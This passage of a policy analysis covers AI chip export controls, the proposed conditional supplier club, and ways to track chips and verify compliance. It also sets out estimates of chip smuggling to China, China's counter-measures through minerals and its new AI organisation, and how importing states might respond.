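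Members get some benefits that outsiders lack. The Atlantic Council mentions "concierge" help with buying American AI products. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, found few tangible results by the summer. These included a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise customs and shipping in Panama. He favours the coalition but warns that partners will need clearer benefits if it is to last.

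Signing did not exempt countries from American licences either, and Pax Silica did not give them dependable access to chips. The bureau's announcement of the new chip rule is dated 15 November, the same day as the San Francisco Declaration. Singapore signed the declaration and went onto the licence list. The Emirates signed and still needs licences, on favourable terms that it had negotiated separately. Israel signed, but its chip designers cannot qualify for "authorised" status, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those the bureau has not already approved by another route.

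### Which parts of a club governments have tried

| | Binding | Conditional on conduct | Open to compliant states | Safety standard | Multilateral decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework | On paper; never enforced | Partly, through arrangements that doubled a quota | To a larger quota, but not to the top group | Security of chips and model weights only | No |
| Gulf deals | Licence conditions bind the buyers | Yes, on security, reporting and investment | No, each deal is separate | No | No |
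| H200 rule | Yes | Only that of sellers and buyers | No | No | No |
| November 2026 rule | Yes | Yes, on diversion and remote access | No published test for leaving the licence list | No | No |
| Pax Silica | No | No set conditions | No set entry test | No | On joint texts, but not on access |

The United States issued all the binding measures, and the only multilateral measure is non-binding. The incentives on both sides may explain this. The United States can change a licence rule in weeks without consulting Japan or the Netherlands, and it would lose that flexibility if it made the rule a joint commitment. Its partners have little reason to share the blame for a refusal they did not choose. A club would have to offer both sides something better, such as more effective controls for the United States and a real vote for its partners.

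### A foundation for a club, or a sign of other aims

The case for treating these measures as a foundation is that they have already put much in place. Exporters must now find out who uses the chips in foreign data centres. American law applies to advanced chips worldwide, and officials have experience with approved buyers and with conditions that last after delivery. Pax Silica brings most of the supplier states into regular talks, and Bean suggests that shipment data from its Panama project could help enforce export controls. Belfield's plan leaves safety conditions until its last phase, so the absence of a safety standard in 2026 does not rule one out later.

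The Atlantic Council imagines Pax Silica as a "de facto global AI regulatory zone", but for commercial reasons. It argues that common standards would make it easier for companies to sell American AI abroad, where they must meet different national rules. Such standards might help a later club agree on tests, but a market for compatible products can work without denying chips to anyone.

There is more direct evidence that governments want something else. In both its deal with the Emirates and the March draft, Washington wanted security and investment from foreign governments in return for a very large number of chips. The United States would have given up little by also asking for a law on frontier AI, and an eager buyer such as the Emirates might well have agreed. Supplier states in Belfield's first phase would already be working towards an agreed system of safeguards, an aim that today's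 supplier states have not announced.

Pax Silica's growth to 25 signatories does not count against this, because signing requires almost nothing of a country. It is about as weak a sign of commitment as joining a coal phase-out alliance is for a country that burns no coal. The signatures show that many governments want to be near the American supply chain, but it is unknown how many would pass and enforce a law to stay there.

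American policy has also changed direction about every six months. A future administration could add a safety condition to the licence rules as quickly as this one dropped the quotas, and Congress could then make it last, as sponsors of the MATCH Act hope to do for controls on chipmaking machines. But each reversal makes importing states less willing to rely on the rules. A government that received a new licence requirement on the day it signed a declaration of partnership has some reason for distrust, and distrust alone can keep a state out even when it has few other sources of chips.

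The Commerce Department could test the idea of a conditional club without creating one. It already waives the November licence requirement for American-owned buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries. It could offer to extend that waiver to every data centre in any of the five countries that adopted and enforced a law on testing dangerous models, while keeping its checks on Chinese customers. If none accepted, the proposals for a club would look much weaker. The United States would first need such a law itself, because the Malaysian or Brazilian government would be sure to ask why it should regulate more strictly than the country selling the chips.

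## Tracking chips and checking compliance

Before the Commerce Department could extend that waiver to every data centre in Malaysia, it would have to find out whether the chips were still there, who was using them, and whether the Malaysian government enforced its AI law. A club would need the same information about every buyer, and no single method can provide all of it. A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whose model it is training. Even a full record of the chip's work would not show whether the regulator punishes companies that skip a safety test.

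### From the chip plant to the data centre

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that American officials have "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. In Tavenner's (2026) *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says this is because most chip plants are outside the United States and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

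A registry would give each chip an identity at the plant. The number of chips that leave the plant must equal the number in data centres, in transit, in storage or scrapped. A shortfall would show that chips are missing, but not where they went. The records have to start with the order, because a registry can track a chip perfectly and still list the wrong owner. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through intermediaries.

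The registry would not include chips sold before it opened, but their share of world AI computing capacity would shrink. If capacity kept growing at its recent rate, they would make up at most 15 percent of the total after two years.

Chain of custody means that the seller and the buyer both report each transfer, so that officials can compare the two records. Juniewicz made a rough comparison of this kind with customs data in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently, but investigators can use it to decide where to look. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have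 to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give officials a third record to compare.

Once the chips are installed, auditors can check a random sample instead of counting them all. If 1 percent of a site's chips are missing and an auditor looks for 300 chosen at random from the registry, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If 10 percent are missing, checking 29 gives about the same chance. The auditor, not the operator, has to choose the sample, and auditors learn nothing about undeclared sites from a random audit.

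Delay-based checks use a chip's reply time to limit how far it can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds there and back must come from within 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds these checks harder to falsify than satellite positioning, though much less precise. They depend on the chip's key staying secret, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies as their main security problem.

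CSET's researchers compared delay-based checks with inspections in person, by mail and by video, with inventory software and with other ways of locating a chip. According to Tavenner, only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four of their criteria: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. Inspectors would still have to follow up when a chip does not respond.

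### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original text would have given exporters of advanced AI chips 180 days to add location verification and required them to report credible evidence of diversion. It would also have required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study stronger measures, such as tamper protection, which could have become mandatory within two years.

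The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act and the MATCH Act in the final defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The choice between the two could matter a great deal, because the CSET researchers did not think inventory software was secure enough.

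An industry group that includes Nvidia has objected that chip tracking is untested and may not be feasible. Critics cited by CSIS add that major design changes take two or three years, and that many data centres have little or no connection to the internet. Cost is a weaker objection. CSIS estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, values the chips diverted to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion.

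Nvidia also argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Cotton's bill did not require a kill switch, although it left features that slow a chip down for later study, and customers may still suspect that one is present. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and CSIS warns that buyers could turn to suppliers without such features. A club would reduce any one company's risk of losing customers, because all the main suppliers would face the same requirement, but it would also give Chinese chipmakers a selling point.

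On 30 November 2026, under heavy pressure from Congress, Nvidia ordered smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites but has not announced any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The program suggests that location checks can work at least to some extent. But Nvidia loses a customer whenever it reports one, so a club would want somebody else to run the servers used for the checks.

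### Who uses the chips, and for what

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Cloud providers can help determine which, because they know whom they bill. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their indirect owners, according to National Law Review. The rule also adds up the computing power a customer uses across linked sites.

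The legal basis for this rule is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clear authority, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the bill passed the House and stalled in the Senate for more than ten months. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* suggests that Chinese customers could switch from data centres in Malaysia to ones in the suburbs of Washington.

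Knowing who the customer is is enough to check compliance with a rule against Chinese companies, but a safety rule also depends on what the customer is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its unexplained chip time was not enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each running at 40 percent of its rated speed. Over 90 days they provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and a training run the size of GPT-4's would use about 14 million. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 8 million of those hours, the remaining 13.6 million are too few for such a run. An inspector would check the operator's records by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. No such data centre exists yet. Even if one did, a company could split a training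 run between several sites.

Hardware attestation would replace some of that trust. The chip, or a secure processor beside it, measures the code it has loaded and signs the result, and a remote inspector checks this against the code the parties agreed on. Nvidia's location software relies on basic attestation functions in its latest chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* casts doubt on whether existing chips could withstand a determined state, and most of the stronger methods it covers need years of research.

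One of its simpler ideas is to link 128 chips closely to one another but give the group a very slow outside connection. The group could answer users' questions but not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would have to watch the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

In November 2026, the researcher Will Depue claimed that a model's weights can retain traces of the type of chip that generated their starting values. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that his method correctly identified the chip type for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and that it found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. Depue published the work himself, so it needs independent testing. Even if he is right, the method works only when developers release their weights, and it cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from one rented abroad.

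### Whether a government enforces its rules

Measurements on chips can't show how a regulator behaves, so O'Keefe would rely partly on peer review, in which officials from other member states examine the regulator's work. The reviewers would learn most if they picked several training runs themselves and followed each one through the files to see when the company gave notice, who read its test results and what happened if the company was late. Records from cloud providers would help them choose the runs. If nine customers had rented enough compute for a large run but the regulator had received only four notices, the reviewers could ask about the other five.

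Reviewers would also need to know that a company had tested the same model it later released. Attestation could eventually prove this, but it could not show that the test would have revealed a danger. The science of testing models is still at an early stage.

Between reviews, the club could rely on incident reports. Developers would tell their regulator when a model caused serious harm or escaped their control, and the regulator would tell the club. A lack of reports would be hard to interpret, because a country that reports nothing may have careful developers or a government that hides its failures. If every report put a state's chip supply at risk, governments would soon stop reporting, so the club would have to punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

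A club could learn about concealment from employees. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The club could offer similar rewards for evidence of an unreported training run, though an employee in an autocracy would take a much greater risk by reporting one.

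### How much compute leaks

Leakage is compute or AI capability that reaches a state the club meant to exclude. China is the only large case so far, and estimates of the chips diverted there vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The figures below come from Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026), Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) and Juniewicz's trade data.

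| Estimate by | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, an American non-profit | 2023–2025 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Records of individual shipments |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | Over $3 billion through Malaysia | Gap between two countries' trade data |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | Statistical model |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Statistical model |
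| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 276,000 chips | Assumes 4% of planned American production |

Epoch AI's total has a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It depends heavily on the amount of undetected smuggling and on how many of the suspect chips reached China. Court cases and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but these show only the minimum amount of smuggling.

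Belfield's plan treats smuggling as a problem that a registry, audits and secure chips can contain. Nvidia goes further and calls it "a nonfactor". The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports the company's claim that the diversion in recent court cases was less than half of one percent. But that counts only what investigators have found. The true figure could be as high as 1 percent if they found half of it, or 5 percent if they found a tenth.

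Diverted chips can be a small share of American production but a large share of the excluded state's supply. The 276,000 that the Institute for Progress assumes for 2026 are at least 1.7 times its highest estimate of Huawei's output that year. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute. Most chips evidently go where they should, but the newer evidence does not support calling diversion insignificant.

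Rented compute may matter more than smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that it supplies two fifths of China's AI compute, although this predates the November rule. Epoch AI's estimate that a third is smuggled covers only chips physically in China, so the two shares cannot simply be added. If a third of the compute that China does not rent is smuggled, that is another fifth of the total, and rented and smuggled chips together provide about 60 percent of the compute that Chinese companies use. This figure is rough because both estimates are uncertain.

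A smaller state that failed the club's conditions would have less money and fewer connections than China, but it would also need far fewer chips. Ruritania's order for 50,000 chips is less than a fifth of the number assumed to be diverted in 2026. Ruritania would probably pay a high price for smuggled chips, since Expansión cites a report that black-market prices had doubled within months.

Each leaked chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the 750 or so H100s within the November rule's threshold for Chinese customers would need just over two years to do the calculations used to train GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, four years of progress would cut that time to about 12 days. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for similar reasons that chips are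 not a permanent chokepoint. To guard against a fixed level of danger, a club would have to monitor ever smaller sites or accept that some dangerous ones would go unmonitored.

Leakage also raises the share of cheats that inspectors must catch. In the earlier example, they had to catch at least 29 percent when a member could get 30 percent of the chips' value elsewhere. If leakage raised that 30 percent to 50 percent, they would have to catch at least 40 percent.

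### What a club could enforce now

A club that began work in 2027 could limit how many new chips each country bought, check that the chips stayed where buyers had declared them, and require cloud providers to identify their largest customers. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could introduce within about a year. Governments would need more staff to follow up the results, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the American bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

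The club would do best to base penalties on what it can observe. It could suspend deliveries when a site refused an inspection or did not respond to location checks, without proving what had happened inside. It could also confirm that a state had passed the required law and employed people to enforce it. It would have to trust the member's government about most of what happened inside the data centres, and it could not observe military sites that admitted no inspectors.

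Importing states would have to trust the suppliers as well. A government that lets foreign software report on its data centres has only the supplier's word that the software reports nothing else, unless its own experts can examine the code.

With these tools, suppliers could learn within days that 5,000 of Ruritania's chips had stopped responding. But if the chips stayed in place and Ruritania's state-owned company used them for another unreported training run, the club might find out only if an employee revealed it.

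## How China responds when it is left out

A club could expect a chip cutoff to hurt a small country, but China is far larger and has more ways to respond. Since the American export controls of October 2022, it has expanded its own chip industry, restricted exports of minerals that supplier states need, and founded an international AI organisation. China cannot end those controls by complying, so its reactions may have been stronger than they would be to a club willing to admit it.

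### What China can make for itself

Much of the best-known data on Chinese chips comes from people who want to stop those chips from improving. Feith, whose Senate testimony gave the low estimate of Huawei's output, also said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. By his account, Huawei's newest chip in June 2026, the Ascend 950PR, was still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

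InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in its annual report that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market and that this had helped competitors attract more customers and developers. In July, Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many chips into one system and, according to the company, can train large models.

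| Source | Claim | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026 | Feith campaigns for tighter controls |
| Council on Foreign Relations, cited by Feith | Nvidia's best chips are 5 to 8 times as powerful as Huawei's | The paper argues for keeping the controls |
| Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, cited by Feith | A shortage of advanced chips is their main constraint | They want more chips |
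| Nvidia | Its exclusion has strengthened its competitors | It wants to sell in China |
| Huawei | Its linked systems can train large models | It sells them |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre | A research institute with no chips to sell |

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The Institute for Progress counts Huawei's output in equivalents of Nvidia's B300. If a Huawei chip has between a fifth and an eighth of a B300's power, the institute's 62,000 to 160,000 equivalents represent roughly 300,000 to 1.3 million actual chips. A headline about a million Chinese chips could therefore be true without changing the comparison with the United States. Linking weak chips together, as Huawei does, makes a stronger system but doesn't add to the total supply.

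Even if Huawei doubled its output every year, it would need about five and a half to seven years to reach what the institute expects the United States to produce in 2026. Memory and lithography would make such growth difficult. China's memory-maker CXMT is still small, and Chinese plants still rely on ASML's lithography machines, although the country has a lithography company of its own, SMEE.

An importing state looking for another seller could not get much from China yet. If Ruritania wanted the power of 50,000 B300s, its order would take between a third and four fifths of Huawei's 2026 output. China might still favour one or two customers for political reasons, but it could not supply a large group of refusing states. For most of them, Chinese chips therefore add little to *s*, the share of the chips' value available outside the club.

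### How much of this did the controls cause?

Feith argues that export controls did not create China's drive for self-reliance. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without facing comparable controls. This is good evidence that Beijing would have tried to build an AI chip industry even without the controls, but weaker evidence about how quickly it would have succeeded.

A new chipmaker needs customers who will tolerate its chips' faults and rewrite their software to run on them. Alibaba had little reason to do that for Huawei while it could buy better chips from Nvidia. Export controls gave Huawei those customers, as Nvidia complains. Nvidia has an obvious motive for saying so, but the mechanism is plausible.

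Selling China chip-making machines, by contrast, helps its chip industry grow, because Huawei's suppliers need them to make more and better chips. Feith says that loosening the controls would subsidise Chinese self-reliance. This is convincing for machines but much less so for finished chips, because a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip may buy one fewer from Huawei. Hsu and Reynolds' plan to sell China chips under monitoring while withholding the machines fits this distinction well.

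By Bernstein's estimate, Chinese toolmakers greatly increased their share of their home market after 2021, even though Chinese plants could still buy many Dutch and Japanese tools. Subsidies could explain the increase, but so could fear of the next American rule, and the timing does not clearly separate the two. The United States had blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so Chinese companies had reason to prepare well before October 2022.

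China would probably have developed an AI chip industry through industrial policy even without American controls. The controls gave that industry a captive market but also made it harder for the industry to supply that market.

### Minerals as a counter-threat

China has chokepoints too, and it has begun to use them much as the United States uses its own. One is the refining of rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for products such as electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Estimates of China's share of this refining range from about 70 percent, in Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), to 91 percent, in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

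The table below draws on Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

| Announced | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter reviews of graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for American military users |
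| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which need a licence for each case | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery materials and industrial diamonds, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's December 2024 ban came after President Biden expanded American restrictions on chip technology, and observers widely saw it as retaliation. The April 2025 controls followed Trump's tariffs instead. In October, China went further and claimed authority over goods made abroad with its rare earths, a method the United States had long used for chips.

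Under a November 2025 deal with the United States, China suspended the October controls for a year and agreed to issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, as Exame reports. In return, Washington kept certain tariffs on hold, including an extra 100 percent tariff due that month. Washington also shelved a briefly adopted rule that extended export restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a blacklisted one, after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to Feith.

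China's leverage has limits, however. The basic American chip controls survived the deal, and in November 2026 China extended the suspension of its mineral ban even though Washington had just tightened those controls. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the extension was for only two months, roughly until the end of the tariff deal. Beijing kept its general licensing rules, so it could resume the ban quickly.

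A supplier club could lose access to Chinese minerals because of a dispute unrelated to AI. The day after China's latest extension, for example, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. China can also punish one member at a time, as it did with the December 2024 ban, which applied only to the United States. That would make it harder for suppliers to stay united.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of two supplier states, China imposes a penalty of 0.5 a year on each state that restricts its sales. Joint restraint is then worth 0.5 a year instead of 1, and the one-time gain from cheating rises from 3 to 3.5. The discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.75 to 0.875. If the penalty reached 1, restraint would no longer benefit either state, however patient its government was.

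As leverage, minerals have the same weakness as chips, because each threat to withhold them encourages buyers to find another supply. In November 2026, Trump said that American production would catch up with China's within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls that overly optimistic and reports that Beijing is likely to keep its dominance until at least 2030. If so, China could threaten a club for most of the years when the club most needs its members to cooperate.

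### An organisation without an entry test

China has also created an organization where states can discuss AI without accepting American terms. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Yicai, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026), and by mid-August China counted 38 founding members.

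Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, describes the agreement in her column *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). The organisation is open to all states and deals only with civilian AI. Each member has one vote on its council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The agreement provides for a secretariat in Shanghai but no permanent scientific body or compulsory arbitration. It also sets no limit on how much of the budget one donor may provide, so China could gain influence beyond its one vote.

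The organisation was still getting started in December 2026. China was the first to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry spoke in November of making the body operational, according to Xinhua. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two.

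To find out what makes WAICO different, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with 14 other AI governance bodies and texts. They scored how much each emphasises certain principles and calculated

*orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)*

WAICO scored +2, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, and the G7's process −1.5. Only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative it builds on had a clearly positive score, membership open to every state and no test of values. The comparison has weaknesses, since several of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored WAICO from its founders' promises before the agreement existed but scored some of the other bodies from finished legal texts. Still, the agreement has kept membership open to every state, which is the feature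 most likely to attract states that a chip club might refuse.

WAICO is only partly a reaction to exclusion. China proposed it in July 2025, after the chip controls but five months before Pax Silica, and had been seeking more influence over AI standards for years. WAICO also has little to offer a state that needs computing power. Members can discuss joint projects and try to match supply with demand, but they have no right to buy chips. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, which would give each of the 37 founders other than China about 27 a year if they took them all.

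States do not have to choose between the American and Chinese groups yet. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and China's WAICO, while the Emirates and India stayed out of WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. Such a rule would be a mistake for a conditional club, because a country can join WAICO and still regulate its AI developers properly. If the club refused chips to such a country, other governments would conclude that compliance was not enough to get them.

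Chinese open-weight models may attract governments more than WAICO does. A government can download one, adapt it to its own language and run it on its own servers, and no foreign state can take it back. That has mattered more since June 2026, when Washington briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. In October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that all countries should have the basic capability to develop AI independently (Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026)), and open models fit that message.

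The government would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it would need to train one. Open models therefore weaken a club most in countries that mainly want to use AI, where they raise *s* without China selling any chips. They could also spread the dangers the club was meant to contain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay that opposes the American controls, acknowledges that some Chinese models lacked the safeguards against weapons-related misuse that companies such as Anthropic prioritise.

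### Time bought or independence speeded up

Supporters of exclusion, such as Feith, believe it keeps China behind long enough to matter and gives the supplier states something to bargain with. Critics, whose view appears in The Cairo Review, expect it to lead China to build an independent supply chain, after which China would not need to accept anyone's conditions. Some of these predictions can already be compared with events.

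| Prediction | Made by | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI chips will fall further behind | Feith | The gap was large in June, but his figure for 2027 is still a forecast |
| China will go to great lengths to get American chips | Feith | Right about smuggling and renting, but China ordered few H200s |
| Retaliation with minerals will become more costly | The Cairo Review | China widened its controls in October 2025, then suspended much of them |
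| The controls will prevent progress on a shared safety regime | The Cairo Review | There is no such regime, but the two governments have begun talks and agreed on an incident channel |
| The controls make a conflict over Taiwan more likely | The Cairo Review | The absence of a war so far says little about the risk |

Feith has been more accurate about hardware. The critics were right about retaliation but too pessimistic about talks, which began while Washington was still tightening its rules. Neither side has shown that excluding China gives the suppliers useful bargaining power, because the United States has not tried to trade chips for Chinese AI rules, even when it allowed H200 sales.

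Both sides could also be right, but about different years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exclusion cuts China's chip output in half today but raises its growth from 1.5 times a year to 1.8 times. After about four years, China would produce as much as it would have without the controls, and more from then on. A large gap in 2026 therefore doesn't settle the argument. The better test is whether Chinese output grows faster than American output over the next few years, and whether China begins to export AI chips in quantity.

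A four-year delay could be worthwhile if the club's members used it to develop inspections that China might accept, but if they only repeated the ban, they would then face a stronger China with no rules in place.

### Could an offer of chips still work?

China's response to the H200 is the best evidence of how it reacts to being left out, but it is hard to interpret. No H200s had reached China by April 2026, and Feith suggests several possible reasons. Officials may want Chinese developers to depend on Huawei. They may be holding out for Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. Or Chinese companies may already be getting better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad.

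If Beijing is protecting Huawei, a larger offer of chips might make it more resistant. If it is waiting for Blackwells, a better offer could work. If Chinese companies have other sources, suppliers would need to cut those off before any offer looked attractive. The American rule of November 2026 partly tests this last explanation, because it restricts rented chips, which are one such source. A rise in H200 orders during 2027 would suggest that renting had helped keep orders down.

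Protecting Huawei adds a term to the joining condition. Let *D* be the harm that imported chips do to China's own chip industry, as Beijing sees it. China would then accept the club's rules for the sake of the chips if

*p((1 − s)V − D) > C*

Suppose full access is worth 10 to China, it can get 5 elsewhere, and it loses 2 by following the rules. Without *D*, China would need to believe there was at least a 40 percent chance that suppliers would deliver. If *D* is 2, that minimum rises to 67 percent.

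American policy makes that level of trust unlikely. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July and approved the much stronger H200 in December. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill that Feith supports, would write limits on the most capable chips into law and require the Commerce Department to certify sensitive sales to Congress in advance. If it passed, a president who promised China chips in exchange for safety rules might be unable to keep the promise.

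Suppliers could improve the offer by delivering a first batch of chips before China's main obligations began. They would risk losing those chips if Beijing backed out, but the chips would soon fall behind newer ones. China would probably value chip-making machines more because they would strengthen its own industry, and for that reason suppliers would be very unlikely to offer them.

China may accept some rules without being offered chips in return. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to InfoCom. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security and to putting one country's security above that of others. Beijing might therefore accept a narrow rule against losing control of AI for the sake of its own safety, particularly if it helped to write the rule. It might still refuse the same rule as a condition for ending an exclusion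 that it considers illegitimate.

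## What importing states are offered, and whether they accept it

Most importing states have no chip industry to protect, so an offer of chips should appeal to them more than it does to China. If a club attaches a condition to its chips, such a state can accept the condition, buy from a seller outside the club, rent compute abroad, or do without frontier AI. Some states would combine these options, for instance by copying the club's rules into law while their companies rented compute in a country without such rules.

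| Buyer | Main use for chips | Best alternative to joining | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Very large data centres, partly for foreign customers | Data centres in friendly countries | Accept, after bargaining over terms |
| India | A huge home market and national AI projects | Published models, and its market as a bargaining tool | Accept some rules and resist intrusive inspections |
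| Malaysia | Hosting data centres for foreign companies | Almost none | Accept quickly |
| A low-income state | A few small public or university clusters | Published models on rented servers | Sign, but spend little on enforcement |

The Emirates have already accepted security conditions and promised investment in exchange for American chips. But a rich buyer can also put its compute in another country. In February 2025, France and the Emirates signed a framework for a one-gigawatt data centre in France to serve the Emirates, with joint investment of up to $50 billion, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. A club that counted only the chips on Emirati soil would miss this capacity, so it would have to count compute by customer, as American law now does for Chinese companies.

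India has been through a similar dispute before. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay on the fairness of chip controls, recalls that by 1987 the Reagan administration had argued for years over whether to sell India a supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close Soviet ties, but the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray. India founded its own supercomputing centre in 1988 and had a working machine by 1991. India could not build advanced AI chips nearly as fast, but it can also bargain with access to its market, because a club that refused it would lose an enormous number of customers. India has signed the two non-binding Pax Silica declarations, but this is weak evidence of whether it would admit inspectors.

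### What Malaysia did under pressure

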